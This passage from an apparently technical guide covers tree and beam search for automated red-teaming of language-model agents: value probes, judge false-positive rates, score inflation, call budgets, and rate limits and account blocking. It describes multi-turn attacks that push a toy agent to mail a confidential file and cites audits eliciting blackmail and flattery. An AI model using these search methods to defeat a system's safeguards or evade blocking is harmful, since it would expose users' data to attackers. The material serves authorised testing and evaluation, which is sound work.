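| S | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.695 = 0.73 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.01 = 1.01 |

The mean favours B and the maximum favours A. (Values can exceed 1 because they add up scores from several turns, so they aren't probabilities.)

As in the Markov decision process for conversations, the maximum is right if A's endings come from different messages, and the mean is right if they come from different replies to the same message. Real trees mix the two cases, since each child usually pairs a new message with a single sampled reply. The maximum backup scores a lucky reply as if it were a good message, while the mean backup lowers a node's score for bad messages that no attacker would send twice.

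UCT's average partly corrects for bad messages, because it weights each continuation by its visits. If the search has visited A's good ending 18 times and its bad one twice, the average is 0.82, not 0.5. This takes many visits, though. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, propose a compromise called the power mean:

$$\bar X(p)=\left(\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,\bar X_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

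where $\bar X_i$ is the average result of continuation $i$, $n_i$ is its visit count and $n$ is the total. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary average, and larger values move the result towards the maximum. With equal visits, A's endings combine to 0.5 at $p=1$, 0.64 at $p=2$ and 0.76 at $p=4$, so A overtakes B's 0.6 by $p=2$. Dam and colleagues proved that this version of UCT still converges on the best move, and they report that it learned faster than ordinary UCT on standard planning problems.

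In Coulom's tests on Go, the average was more accurate than the maximum until searches reached about 65,000 simulations. He also tried the value of the most-visited move, which is less likely to be high by chance, but after 128 simulations it overrated positions almost as much as the maximum did. An attack search usually compares a handful of messages at each node, so its maximum should be less inflated than in Go.

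### Reading a forecast from the target's activations

When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. In *Value Probes* (October 2026), Jonathan Jao and Andrew Lampinen tested whether a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, could predict where a conversation was heading.

For each node, they take the activations from one layer of the target model and average them over the latest message and reply. The model has the whole conversation as context, so the average can also reflect earlier turns. If $h$ is the resulting list of numbers, the value estimate is

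$$\hat V = w^\top h$$

where $w$ is a list of weights. Jao and Lampinen fit the weights by least squares so that the estimates match the backed-up judge scores, and they leave the target model unchanged. If the judge gives three successive turns scores of 0, 0 and 1, the training values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The probe therefore learns to rate the first turn highly even though its present score is 0.

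They train an Expected Value Probe on mean backups and a Max Value Probe on maximum backups for each behaviour and model size.

The probe then guides a beam search. At each turn, the search holds four conversations, and the attacker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes two possible next messages for each. The target replies to all eight messages. The search then keeps the four conversations with the highest estimates and permanently drops the others. The search runs for 12 turns, so each audit collects 96 replies from the target.

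One weakness of this design is that the probe's training values add up the scores from all later turns, while the reported result is the highest score. A conversation that stays at 0.3 for 12 turns has a starting value of 2.15, while one that stays at 0 until it fully succeeds on the last turn has a starting value of 0.31. Even with perfect estimates of these values, the search would drop the conversation that succeeds. Training the probe on the highest later score would fit the reported result better.

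### What the probe added over Petri and random selection

Jao and Lampinen compared their search with Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic (*Petri*, 2025). A researcher describes a scenario, and an attacker model plays the user, simulates any tools, and can roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge scores the finished transcripts. Petri therefore also explores a tree, but it follows one branch at a time, and the attacker model decides when to abandon it. Anthropic found that early versions seldom rolled back and kept pressing targets that had already refused, so it changed the instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks.

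Petri is a reasonable baseline because evaluators use it. Anthropic has included it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, has taken over its development from Anthropic.

The experiment covered 18 behaviours, including flattery of users' false beliefs, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. The targets were the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and each method ran ten times for every combination of behaviour and model. To equalise token use, Jao and Lampinen counted each Petri audit only until it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. They calculated separate cut-offs for the attacker's and the target's tokens and used the later one, which favours Petri.

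The table shows the average peak score, where an audit's peak score is the highest score that a judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6 again) gave to any of its nodes.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random selection | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Expected Value Probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
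| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement over Petri did not require a value estimate. Beam search that kept four of the eight conversations at random beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on the other two. The probes added another 0.06 to 0.10, and the 95% confidence intervals for this gain excluded zero at every model size.

The larger of these gains is harder to explain. Jao and Lampinen credit the breadth of the search and its repeated scoring of sibling branches, but random selection ignores scores, so of the two, only breadth could explain its lead. The experiment also matches the methods on tokens, not on the number of scored replies. If the Petri audits contained fewer replies, their peak scores would tend to be lower even if the conversations were just as good. This doesn't affect the comparison between the probes and random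 selection, because all the beam searches score the same number of replies.

The probes did about as well as forecasts from Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, without the forecasts' three extra judge calls per candidate. The Max Value Probe's average was within 0.04 of the forecasts' at every model size, and the differences could be due to chance. On the 27B model, matching the forecasts means little because they didn't clearly beat random selection (a gain of 0.04 ± 0.07), but both probes did beat it.

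The choice of backup made little difference. The Max Value Probe was ahead by 0.04 on the 4B model, and the two probes tied on the larger ones. With only two candidate messages per conversation, the best and the average continuation may be too similar for the choice to matter.

### Transfer to a newer model

A well-behaved model's transcripts rarely get high scores from the judge, so they make poor training data for probes. Jao and Lampinen therefore also trained probes for larger models on transcripts from Gemma 3 4B. They ran each larger model on these transcripts, recorded its activations, and kept the original judge scores. On Gemma 3 12B and 27B, these transferred probes matched the ones trained on each model's own conversations to within about 0.01.

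They also worked on Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation. Both versions of the probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection, and beat random selection on 15 of the 18 behaviours. A developer could therefore prepare probes from an old model before auditing a new one. The Gemma 4 test didn't include Petri, an Opus forecast or a probe trained on the model's own conversations, so it doesn't show how much the transfer reduces performance.

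The transfer is encouraging because probes can learn shortcuts. In an earlier experiment, Jao and Lampinen trained probes on matched pairs of conversations to detect behaviours. Two of the four methods of making these pairs produced probes that scored 0.94 on test pairs made the same way, but averaged 0.51 and 0.43 on pairs made by other methods (chance is 0.5). One probe had apparently learned to recognise another model's writing style, and the other the length of the text.

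The method needs access to the target's activations, so it suits open-weight models and developers testing their own models, but not testers who can reach a model only through an API. The published tests cover one model family and use only beam search. MCTS appears only as a proposal for future work. In that proposal, the probe would set the starting values of new nodes and replace most rollouts, as AlphaGo's value network did in part. The search would run real continuations only where the probe's estimates were close.

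### How a search finds the judge's mistakes

A judge that is nearly always right can still be unreliable across a whole search. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 96 harmless replies is

$$1-0.99^{96}\approx 0.62$$

| False-positive rate | 12 replies | 96 replies | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
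| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 1% | 11% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 46% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If the toy agent really failed in 5 of 100 test cases and the tester counted any flagged reply as a successful attack, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would raise the reported attack success rate to about 64%.

In practice, the judge's errors aren't independent. Replies in the same tree share much of their text, so false alarms tend to cluster, which lowers the chance of having at least one. But the search also steers toward replies that the judge scores too high, which raises that chance. The 62% could therefore be too high or too low.

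A false-positive rate of 1% may also be too low. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight ways of judging attacks. The judge from JailbreakRadar caught 98.63% of real successes, but only 29.09% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Even if only 1% of the test responses were real successes, this would imply a false-positive rate of about 2.4%, and if 20% were, the rate would be about 60%. StrongREJECT, a stricter judge, caught only 25.71% of real successes. Some disagreement comes from different definitions of success. *JailMeter* requires a complete answer to the harmful request, while *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also counts partial success.

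*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human ratings of more than 6,000 responses from attacks on open models. On a balanced sample, the judges did only slightly better than chance. They might do better on ordinary transcripts, because the human raters saw only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. That filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are much easier to classify. But an attack search also returns only what its own judge has flagged, so the result is quite relevant to the transcripts a tester reads.

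The same audit included Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the text. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false positives. The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. With a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 30%, the corrected rate is 24%. This correction underestimates the success rate when a test case has several flagged responses, because only one needs to be harmful. With five independent flagged responses at the same precision, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per case instead of stopping at the first.

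A judge can also score a promising conversation too low, and in beam search that mistake is permanent. If the search has a 5% chance of dropping the only workable line at each of 12 turns, the line survives $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, of the time. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) proves a general version of this result and shows that wrongly continuing a hopeless line is less damaging in an exhaustive search, where it adds only a limited amount of work. The score that guides a search should therefore be fairly lenient, but the score that decides what counts as a success should be strict.

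### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the highest score inflates the result even if the scores are right on average. Suppose a search runs 16 attacks ten times each, and every attack works 30% of the time. By chance, the best of them will succeed in about 56% of its runs on average. *HAVER* (2024) notes that this bias can be large when there are few samples or many options. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) points out that it is worst when the options are about equally good.

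Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for cases where the options really do differ. If the true success rates have standard deviation $s$ and the measurement errors have standard deviation $e$, the best of $K$ options is overstated on average by

$$\frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 draws. The formula assumes normally distributed rates and errors. Suppose the 16 attacks average 30% but vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten runs each, the measurement error is about 14 points, and the winner will score about 61% on average while its true rate is about 40%. The search has found a better-than-average attack, but the score overstates it by about 21 points.

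Hu and Tang measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score best. With 16 test questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on other questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These were ordinary classification and mathematics tasks, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in an attack search.

The peak scores in *Value Probes* are also maxima, so the judge's errors tend to inflate them. If all 96 replies deserved a score of 0.5 and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the peak would average about 0.75. Averaging ten audits makes the figure more stable but doesn't remove this bias. A peak score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the model shows the behaviour 80% of the time.

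### Confirming a success

A tester can reduce false alarms by having a second judge, one that played no part in the search, score the flagged transcripts. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and their errors are independent, the chance that both will flag at least one of 96 harmless replies is about 1%. But if the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, the chance is 38%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so people still need to read some of the transcripts, even when more judges are added. Anthropic advises calibrating Petri's judge on a small set of manually reviewed transcripts. Anthropic also found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family, which is a reason to use a second judge from a different family than the target.

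As another easy check, Jao and Lampinen suggest removing all of the target's replies and scoring what is left. If the score stays high, the judge is scoring the scenario rather than anything the target did.

Fresh runs correct the inflated estimate for the winning attack. If it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs during the search and then in 8 of 20 new ones, the tester should report 40%, not the pooled 14 of 30, because the attack was chosen partly on its first ten runs. In Hu and Tang's experiments, retesting on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the bias on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The new runs must include new replies from the agent, because the same judge rereading the same transcript will mostly repeat its original mistake.

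The best way to check an agent with tools is to look at what it did. The toy agent might say that it has sent the file without calling the mail tool, and a judge that reads only the conversation could count this as a breach. The agent might also send the file and then apologise. In both cases, the mail log shows whether the agent sent the file.

Such checks also need to be accurate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied programs that repeatedly generate code until it passes a set of tests. More attempts couldn't make up for gaps in the tests, and when wrong answers were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A check for the toy agent could have similar gaps if it used only file names and counted a blank file as a leak. It should compare the file's contents and the recipient's address with the rule. Behaviours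 such as flattery leave no record that can be checked this way, so a judge or a human reader still has to make the final decision.

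## Dividing a limited budget between depth and breadth

Resampled replies, second judgements and confirmation runs all draw on the same budget as the search. With what is left, a tester can follow a few lines of attack for many turns or many lines for a few turns. The tester can work out how far either plan can go by counting model calls.

### What a simulation costs

One turn of a conversation takes three calls: the attacker model writes a message, the target agent replies, and the judge scores the reply. A simulation adds one turn to the tree and then plays out $k$ more in a rollout, so it uses $3(k+1)$ calls. With a three-turn rollout, that is 12 calls, or 9 if the judge scores only the last reply.

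Tool-using agents cost more, because one request can take many model calls. The number of calls to the target needed to test a single planted text is

$$\text{tasks}\times\text{steps per task}\times\text{repeats}$$

Testing one attack text on 20 ten-step tasks, with three runs per task, takes 600 model calls. AgentVigil tried 30 new attack texts on AgentDojo, which would take more than 10,000 calls at about 35 runs per text and ten steps per run.

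Call counts also hide the cost of long conversations, because a language model processes the whole transcript again at every turn. If the agent's instructions take up $S$ tokens and each exchange adds $m$, then over $L$ turns the target reads about

$$L\,S+m\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

tokens, leaving aside the newest message. The second term grows with the square of the length. The attacker model and the judge usually reread the transcript too.

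Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the model's processing of a text and charges less when a later call begins with exactly the same text. The table assumes 2,000 tokens of instructions, 500 tokens per exchange, and cached tokens priced at a tenth of the normal rate.

| Turns | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19,500 | 6,000 |
| 12 | 57,000 | 12,450 |
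| 24 | 186,000 | 30,750 |

A 12-turn conversation costs 2.9 times as much to read as a six-turn one without caching, but 2.1 times as much with it, so caching makes depth less expensive relative to breadth.

Tree search suits caching because all the branches below a node share the same opening. But caches often expire within minutes, so a search that jumps between distant branches may repeatedly incur the full price. A timestamp near the start of the agent's instructions also prevents a cache match. Caching doesn't lower the price of the text the models write.

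Some systems also store complete replies and return them whenever the same request comes in. The tester should switch this off, because otherwise ten repeats of a message will return the same reply ten times and the agent will look perfectly consistent.

Calls to different models also take different amounts of computation. Wei and colleagues estimate the computation for a call as $2PT$, where $P$ is the model's number of parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens. By this estimate, a call to a target with 70 billion parameters takes ten times as much computation as a call of the same length to a judge with 7 billion.

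### What 600 calls buy

Suppose the tester has 600 calls for one attack goal against the toy agent, enough for 200 turns.

| Plan | Calls | What 600 calls cover |
|---|---|---|
| Every line, with four messages per turn | 3 per node | All lines to turn 3, and 116 of the 256 nodes at turn 4 |
| Separate six-turn conversations | 18 each | 33 conversations |
| MCTS with three-turn rollouts | 12 per simulation | 50 simulations |
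| MCTS without rollouts | 3 per simulation | 200 simulations |
| Beam search with 4 live nodes, 2 candidates each and 12 turns | 288 | Two searches |
| The same beam search with three judge calls per reply | 480 | One search, with 120 calls left over |

Exhaustive search is the first method to run out of budget. With four possible messages per turn, searching every sequence of messages to depth 3 takes 84 nodes, depth 4 takes 340, and depth 5 takes 1,364. Each extra turn multiplies the number of nodes by about four, so a budget ten times as large adds only one or two turns.

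If MCTS spread the 50 simulations evenly over a tree with four messages per node, it would try all four openings and all 16 second messages, but fewer than half of the third messages (30 of 64). UCT spreads them unevenly, so it can search some branches more deeply, but only by leaving others almost unexplored.

The beam search in the table has the same dimensions as the one in *Value Probes*, with 96 target calls. Judging each reply three times adds 288 judge calls, which is 60% of the 480 calls in the table. Wei and colleagues found that spending roughly 20–30% of the computation on evaluation gave reliable gains across the studies they surveyed. A judge much smaller than the target could stay within that range even with three calls per reply.

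Before the search starts, the tester should reserve enough calls to confirm a success. Replaying a fixed six-turn script with fresh replies takes six target calls and one judge call, so 20 replays use 140 calls. That leaves 460 calls for the search, enough for 38 simulations with three-turn rollouts.

### Why UCT's guarantee says little about 50 simulations

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT eventually settles on the best move, but this can take a very long time. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree that shows how long it can take.

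At each of $D$ turns, the search can either stop and collect a score or continue. Stopping at the first turn scores $(D-1)/D$, and each later stop scores $1/D$ less. Only continuing at every turn scores 1. With six turns, the stops score 0.83, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. A conversation could follow this pattern if the toy agent offered a minor concession at once but became more guarded before sending the file.

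UCT finds lower scores as it searches deeper, so it keeps returning to the first stopping point. Coquelin and Munos attribute this to the exploration bonus, which accounts for random error in a node's average score but not for the poor continuations that lower that average.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proofs and extended the result to PUCT. With equal priors, the number of trials before the search first finds the best line is at least

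$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

where $c$ is the exploration constant multiplied by the prior. For 20 turns and $c=2$, this is $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$ trials, in a tree that has only about a million possible lines. (The paper prints $2^{2048}$ for this example, but its formula doesn't reach that number until 24 turns.)

This worst case is rather artificial. The scores in the tree are deterministic, and Orseau and Munos point out that the bounds don't apply to a search that never visits a finished line twice. An attack tree is unlikely to mislead the search at every turn.

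One step in the proof is more useful to a tester with a small budget. It shows that, before the first success, the search has visited each node on the winning line at most half as often as the node above it. For a line of $D$ turns, the search therefore needs at least $2^{D-1}$ trials before its first success, which is 32 for six turns, 64 for seven and 2,048 for 12. With 50 simulations, it cannot find the winning line in a trap of this kind if that line has seven or more turns.

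Coquelin and Munos also proposed a safer rule, with a bonus that grows exponentially with the number of turns remaining. It avoids the worst case but initially samples all the openings almost equally for a very long time. Over 50 simulations, it would hardly differ from cycling through them.

UCT's goal also differs slightly from the tester's. Its bandit rule is designed to limit regret, the total amount lost by trying inferior moves during the search. In an attack search, a failed simulation only uses up its 12 calls, and the tester cares about the quality of the line of attack the search ends with.

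### Sequential halving and Gumbel noise

Sequential halving is designed for that goal. The search divides its simulations into rounds of equal size, splits each round equally among the surviving candidates, and then drops the worse half. With eight openings and 50 simulations, there are three rounds.

| Round | Openings left | Simulations per opening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
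| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

This uses 48 simulations, or 576 calls. Each finalist gets 14 simulations, compared with six if the search had divided the budget equally among all eight candidates.

The risk is that the search drops a good opening in the first round and never tries it again. An opening that works 40% of the time has a 36% chance of failing its first two trials. If the tester starts with four openings, the search needs only two rounds and can give each opening six trials in the first, which lowers the chance that the good one fails every trial to about 5%. Graded scores from the judge also help, because two failed trials can receive different scores.

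Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, combined sequential halving with another technique for choosing the candidates at the root. Suppose the attacker model has written 24 openings and the search can afford to try eight. It could take the eight with the highest priors, but then every search would start from the same obvious ones. Instead, the method gives each opening $a$ the score

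$$f(a)=g(a)+\log P(a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the prior and $g(a)$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. Taking the eight highest scores is equivalent to drawing eight different openings at random, with likelier ones having a better chance. After the simulations, the method adds a term for the results:

$$\sigma(a)=(50+N_{\max})\,v(a)$$

Here $v(a)$ is the opening's value and $N_{\max}$ is the largest visit count at the root. This term far outweighs the prior. After two visits to each opening, a lead of 0.5 in value adds 26 points, while a prior six times as high adds only 1.8. That weighting seems fine for Ugadiarov and colleagues, who worked on mathematics problems with a trained value network and no random replies. Against the toy agent, one lucky success in two trials would produce the same lead, so a tester should use a much smaller multiplier.

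Below the root, the method also avoids trying every message once. An untried message gets a provisional value that mixes the network's prediction with the average of its tried siblings, weighting the siblings more heavily as they get more visits. If the network predicts 0.2 and the siblings average 0.6 after three visits, the provisional value is $(0.2+3\times0.6)/4=0.5$. The search then picks the message whose share of visits is furthest below the target share computed from its prior and value.

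*When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) notes that this kind of root search can improve on the original policy even with very few simulations.

The guarantee that *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* cites is modest, though. It compares the search with a single random draw from the prior, and a noisy value estimate can weaken the guarantee.

### Opening new branches slowly

Because an attacker model can always write another message, *progressive widening* limits the number of children a node can have and raises the limit as the node gets more visits. A common form allows

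$$\lfloor C\,N^{\alpha}\rfloor$$

children after $N$ visits. With $C=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a node can have two children after four visits, three after nine and seven after 49. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the tree narrower and deeper.

Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, let the option of writing a new message compete with the existing ones. Its score is

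$$\mu+\lambda\rho\,\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the existing messages' first scores, $\rho$ is the share of the budget that remains, and $\lambda$ is a constant that they set to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, this can never exceed the best message's first score. The search therefore widens a node only after later results have pulled down the average of its leading message, which is a sensible time to look for another.

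Breadth is useful only if the messages differ. In tests of *SYMPHONY* on programming tasks, a single language model that wrote four candidates produced four different ones in under 20% of cases, while a group of three models did so in over 80%. Changing the sampling temperature made little difference. A tester who uses four branches should check how many distinct ideas they contain, and may get more from a second attacker model than from a fifth branch.

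### Changing course as the budget runs down

UCT behaves the same way whether 500 calls remain or five, even though a late discovery is worth less because fewer calls are left to follow it up. Miyamoto and colleagues account for this by multiplying the exploration bonus by $\rho$, which shrinks as the budget is spent. In the earlier example with openings A, B and C, UCT chose C, which had failed its only trial. With this change, the search would still choose C early on, but it would switch to A once it had spent about 62% of the budget.

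The method also adds a bonus for deeper nodes, which grows towards the end of the search to help it finish its answers. This is risky in an attack search because it rewards long conversations even when the attack has made no progress. The bonus also seems to add little. The table averages the method's results on hard mathematics problems over two models and three budgets.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
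| Plain MCTS | 51.7% |
| Shrinking exploration bonus only | 54.2% |
| Budget-dependent widening only | 49.5% |
| Both, without the depth bonus | 56.4% |
| All three changes | 56.2% |

The shrinking exploration bonus is the easiest change to make and gives more than half of the gain on its own. Each result comes from only two runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, designed a similar method for agents with limits on both tokens and tool calls. They choose the next node at random, with probability proportional to

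$$V^{1/r}$$

where $V$ is the node's value and $r$ is the remaining share of whichever budget is closer to running out. Suppose two nodes have values of 0.6 and 0.3. At the start, the search picks the better one 67% of the time. With half the budget left, it does so 80% of the time, and with a tenth left, 99.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues' search goes deeper when a step raises the value and tries an alternative when it doesn't. In an attack, this rule can undervalue preparatory steps, as a score of the present state does. They prove that their search will probably reach a final answer within a stated budget, but that answer may be wrong. The equivalent for an attack search would be a guarantee that it will probably finish a conversation within the budget, whether or not the attack works.

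### Pruning, shorter rollouts and early stopping

Pruning has the largest effect on how deep the search can go. If the search scores all four messages at each node but continues only the best two, five turns take 124 nodes instead of 1,364, so the 600 calls are enough to reach turn 5 with some left over. However, the search never returns to the messages it drops, so it can't correct the judge's early mistakes.

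Shorter rollouts allow more simulations. With 600 calls, the search can run 33 simulations with five-turn rollouts, 50 with three-turn rollouts, 100 with one-turn rollouts or 200 with none. But a rollout has to be long enough to reach the point where attacks succeed. The unsafe conversations in LLaVAShield's dataset averaged just under four turns, and a three-turn rollout from an opening message ends at turn 4. A one-turn rollout would end at turn 2, which may be too early for an attack to have succeeded. A tester could first find out how many turns successful attacks tend to take, set the depth accordingly, and use the remaining calls for breadth.

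A value estimate can replace part of the rollout. At turn 2 of a 12-turn conversation, completing the rollout takes ten attacker calls and ten target calls, while a value probe needs at most one extra pass through the target model. A good prior, as used in PUCT, also reduces the number of calls used on weak messages.

A search can stop early after a confirmed success or when its scores look good enough. Stopping after a confirmed success is usually worthwhile. If a tester has 20 cases with 600 calls each, and ten of them succeed after 100 calls, stopping those ten frees 5,000 calls for the others. Stopping on a confident score is less reliable. Miyamoto and colleagues tested LiteSearch, which stops this way to save tokens, and found that it often stopped too soon and left part of the budget unused.

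### Repeating a line or starting a new one

When the agent's replies are random, a failed attack may be worth retrying. Suppose 10% of new six-turn lines are workable, meaning that the final message succeeds 40% of the time, and the rest never work. A new line then succeeds 4% of the time. Suppose also that the toy agent opens the confidential folder and stops, and that half of all lines with such a near miss are workable. Retrying the final message of that line then succeeds 20% of the time.

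| Failed repeats since the near miss | Chance that the line is workable | Chance that the next repeat succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 26% | 11% |
| 4 | 11% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 7% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 1% | 0.4% |

If only the chance of success mattered, the tester should switch to a new line after five failed repeats, when another repeat has a 2.9% chance of succeeding and a new line has a 4% chance. But a new line takes 18 calls, while resending the final message from the same node takes two, one to the target and one to the judge. Repeating therefore has a higher chance of success per call until the ninth failure.

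Because a repeat takes only two calls, even a line without a near miss is worth repeating a few times. After one failure, the line's chance of being workable falls from 10% to about 6%, but the next repeat still has a 2.5% chance of success. Under these assumptions, the tester should give up on the line after five failures in total.

If the tester can't return directly to a node and must replay all six turns, each repeat takes seven calls, and the tester should drop the near miss after seven failures. The calculation assumes that the randomness is in the last reply. If the line fails because of how the agent answered the second message, resending the sixth will not help. A tester who wants to find several different weaknesses should switch sooner than calculated, because another success on the same line adds little.

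If the tree stores only one reply per message, the search can't send the same message again unless the tester adds "resend" as a separate move.

### Budgets and results in recent searches

Published searches use budgets close to those in the example. LLaVAShield, for example, uses 30 cycles, and *COMPASS* uses 48 simulations. Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts and depths of 8 to 20 as typical for mathematics. For agents, they list 20 to 50 rollouts, and the length of the task determines the depth.

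*SYMPHONY* includes figures for three earlier language-model searches on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information.

| Search | Success with 10 trajectories | Success with 50 trajectories | Average nodes, 10 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 34% | 49% | 34 and 84 |
| RAP | 44% | 54% | 32 and 71 |
| LATS | 44% | 61% | 28 and 67 |

Five times as many trajectories added 10 to 17 points. The trees grew by a factor of less than 2.5, probably because the searches stopped once they had solved a question. The test environment immediately confirms a correct answer, much as the mail log confirms a breach, so extra attempts can only help. *SYMPHONY* itself reached 59% and 79% with ten trajectories, but it used different models, so its higher scores don't show how much its search helped.

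More search can also make results worse. Ugadiarov and colleagues compared PUCT with their own method on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a number puzzle (Game24), using Llama2-7B.

| Search | Task | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT | GSM8K | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| Sequential halving with Gumbel noise | GSM8K | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| PUCT | Game24 | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
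| Sequential halving with Gumbel noise | Game24 | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the budgets ranged from under 2,000 tokens to about 17,000. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind PUCT's wrong answers and found that it had put most of its visits into a few moves, and that larger budgets made this worse. In a separate test with 50 simulations, their method scored 60.1%. Replacing sequential halving with PUCT lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

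Their method did slightly worse than PUCT with the smallest budgets, so it doesn't help when there are almost no simulations. The larger budgets were also tested with wider and deeper trees, which makes it hard to tell how much of PUCT's decline is due to the number of simulations.

Miyamoto and colleagues varied only the number of output tokens. These are their results on the hardest problems in MATH500.

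| Model | Search | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain MCTS | 33.3% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Budget-guided | 39.3% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain MCTS | 61.9% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Budget-guided | 66.2% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain MCTS | 70.4% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Budget-guided | 78.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

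For plain MCTS, the second 10,000 tokens added 4 to 8 points and the third added at most 2.4. The budgets exclude the tokens that the models read and the cost of running the reward model, which acts as the judge. In an attack search, these could make up most of the total cost.

All of these curves measure how well language models solve problems. The curve for an attack search could level off much earlier if the agent has one obvious weakness, or much later if success depends on a rare reply. A tester can plot the same kind of curve by recording the number of calls before the first success in each case. If first successes are still occurring regularly near the 600th call, the budget was too small to support a claim that the remaining cases are safe.

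### Limits on computation and limits on attempts

A budget of 600 calls limits computation, which the tester can increase by paying more. A live service may also limit how many messages it accepts before it slows the sender down or blocks the account. Only the 200 calls to the target count towards this second limit, so it doesn't restrict how often the tester can run the attacker model and the judge.

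Rate limits mainly slow searches down, some more than others. *Value Probes* notes that beam search can run its branches in parallel, while Monte Carlo methods are sequential because each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. If every call takes ten seconds, running 50 simulations of 12 calls one after another takes 100 minutes. A beam search that handles its eight candidates at the same time can finish 12 turns in six minutes if the rate limit allows eight messages at once.

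Blocked accounts are a harder limit. If each hostile message has a 2% chance of getting the account blocked, the account has an 89% chance of surviving a six-turn conversation but less than a 2% chance of surviving 200 messages. The risk per message probably rises during a search, since dozens of variations on one request are easier to notice than a single request.

When computation is scarce, the tester should keep judge calls and rollouts to a minimum, but when attempts are scarce, it makes sense to spend far more computation on each message, for example by having the attacker model write 50 candidates and sending only the best, or by searching against a simulator first. Li and colleagues' rule can handle both limits if the tester treats attempts as another budget. With half of the calls left but only a tenth of the attempts, $r$ would be 0.1, and the search would concentrate on its best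 line.

An authorised tester can usually ask the operator to lift the rate limits and disable blocking for the test account. The tester can then run a much longer search than most outsiders could, which helps find weaknesses but overstates what one attacker could do with one account. If the operator keeps the detection system running and records when it would have blocked the account, a single test can measure the success rate both with and without blocking. For example, the search might find a breach in 9 of 20 cases within 200 messages, but in only 2 of 20 before the account would have been blocked.

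## Checking tree search against simpler methods at equal cost

A tester with 600 calls for one attack goal could use them on a tree search, 33 separate six-turn conversations, or a few hundred variations on one message. The last two are much easier to set up, so tree search is worth using only if it finds more failures with the same number of calls. We can't tell whether it does from the ablations of LLaVAShield, DAMON, RedHit and CoDeL, because the versions without the full search had smaller or unstated budgets, or used fixed attacks.

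### Rules for a fair comparison

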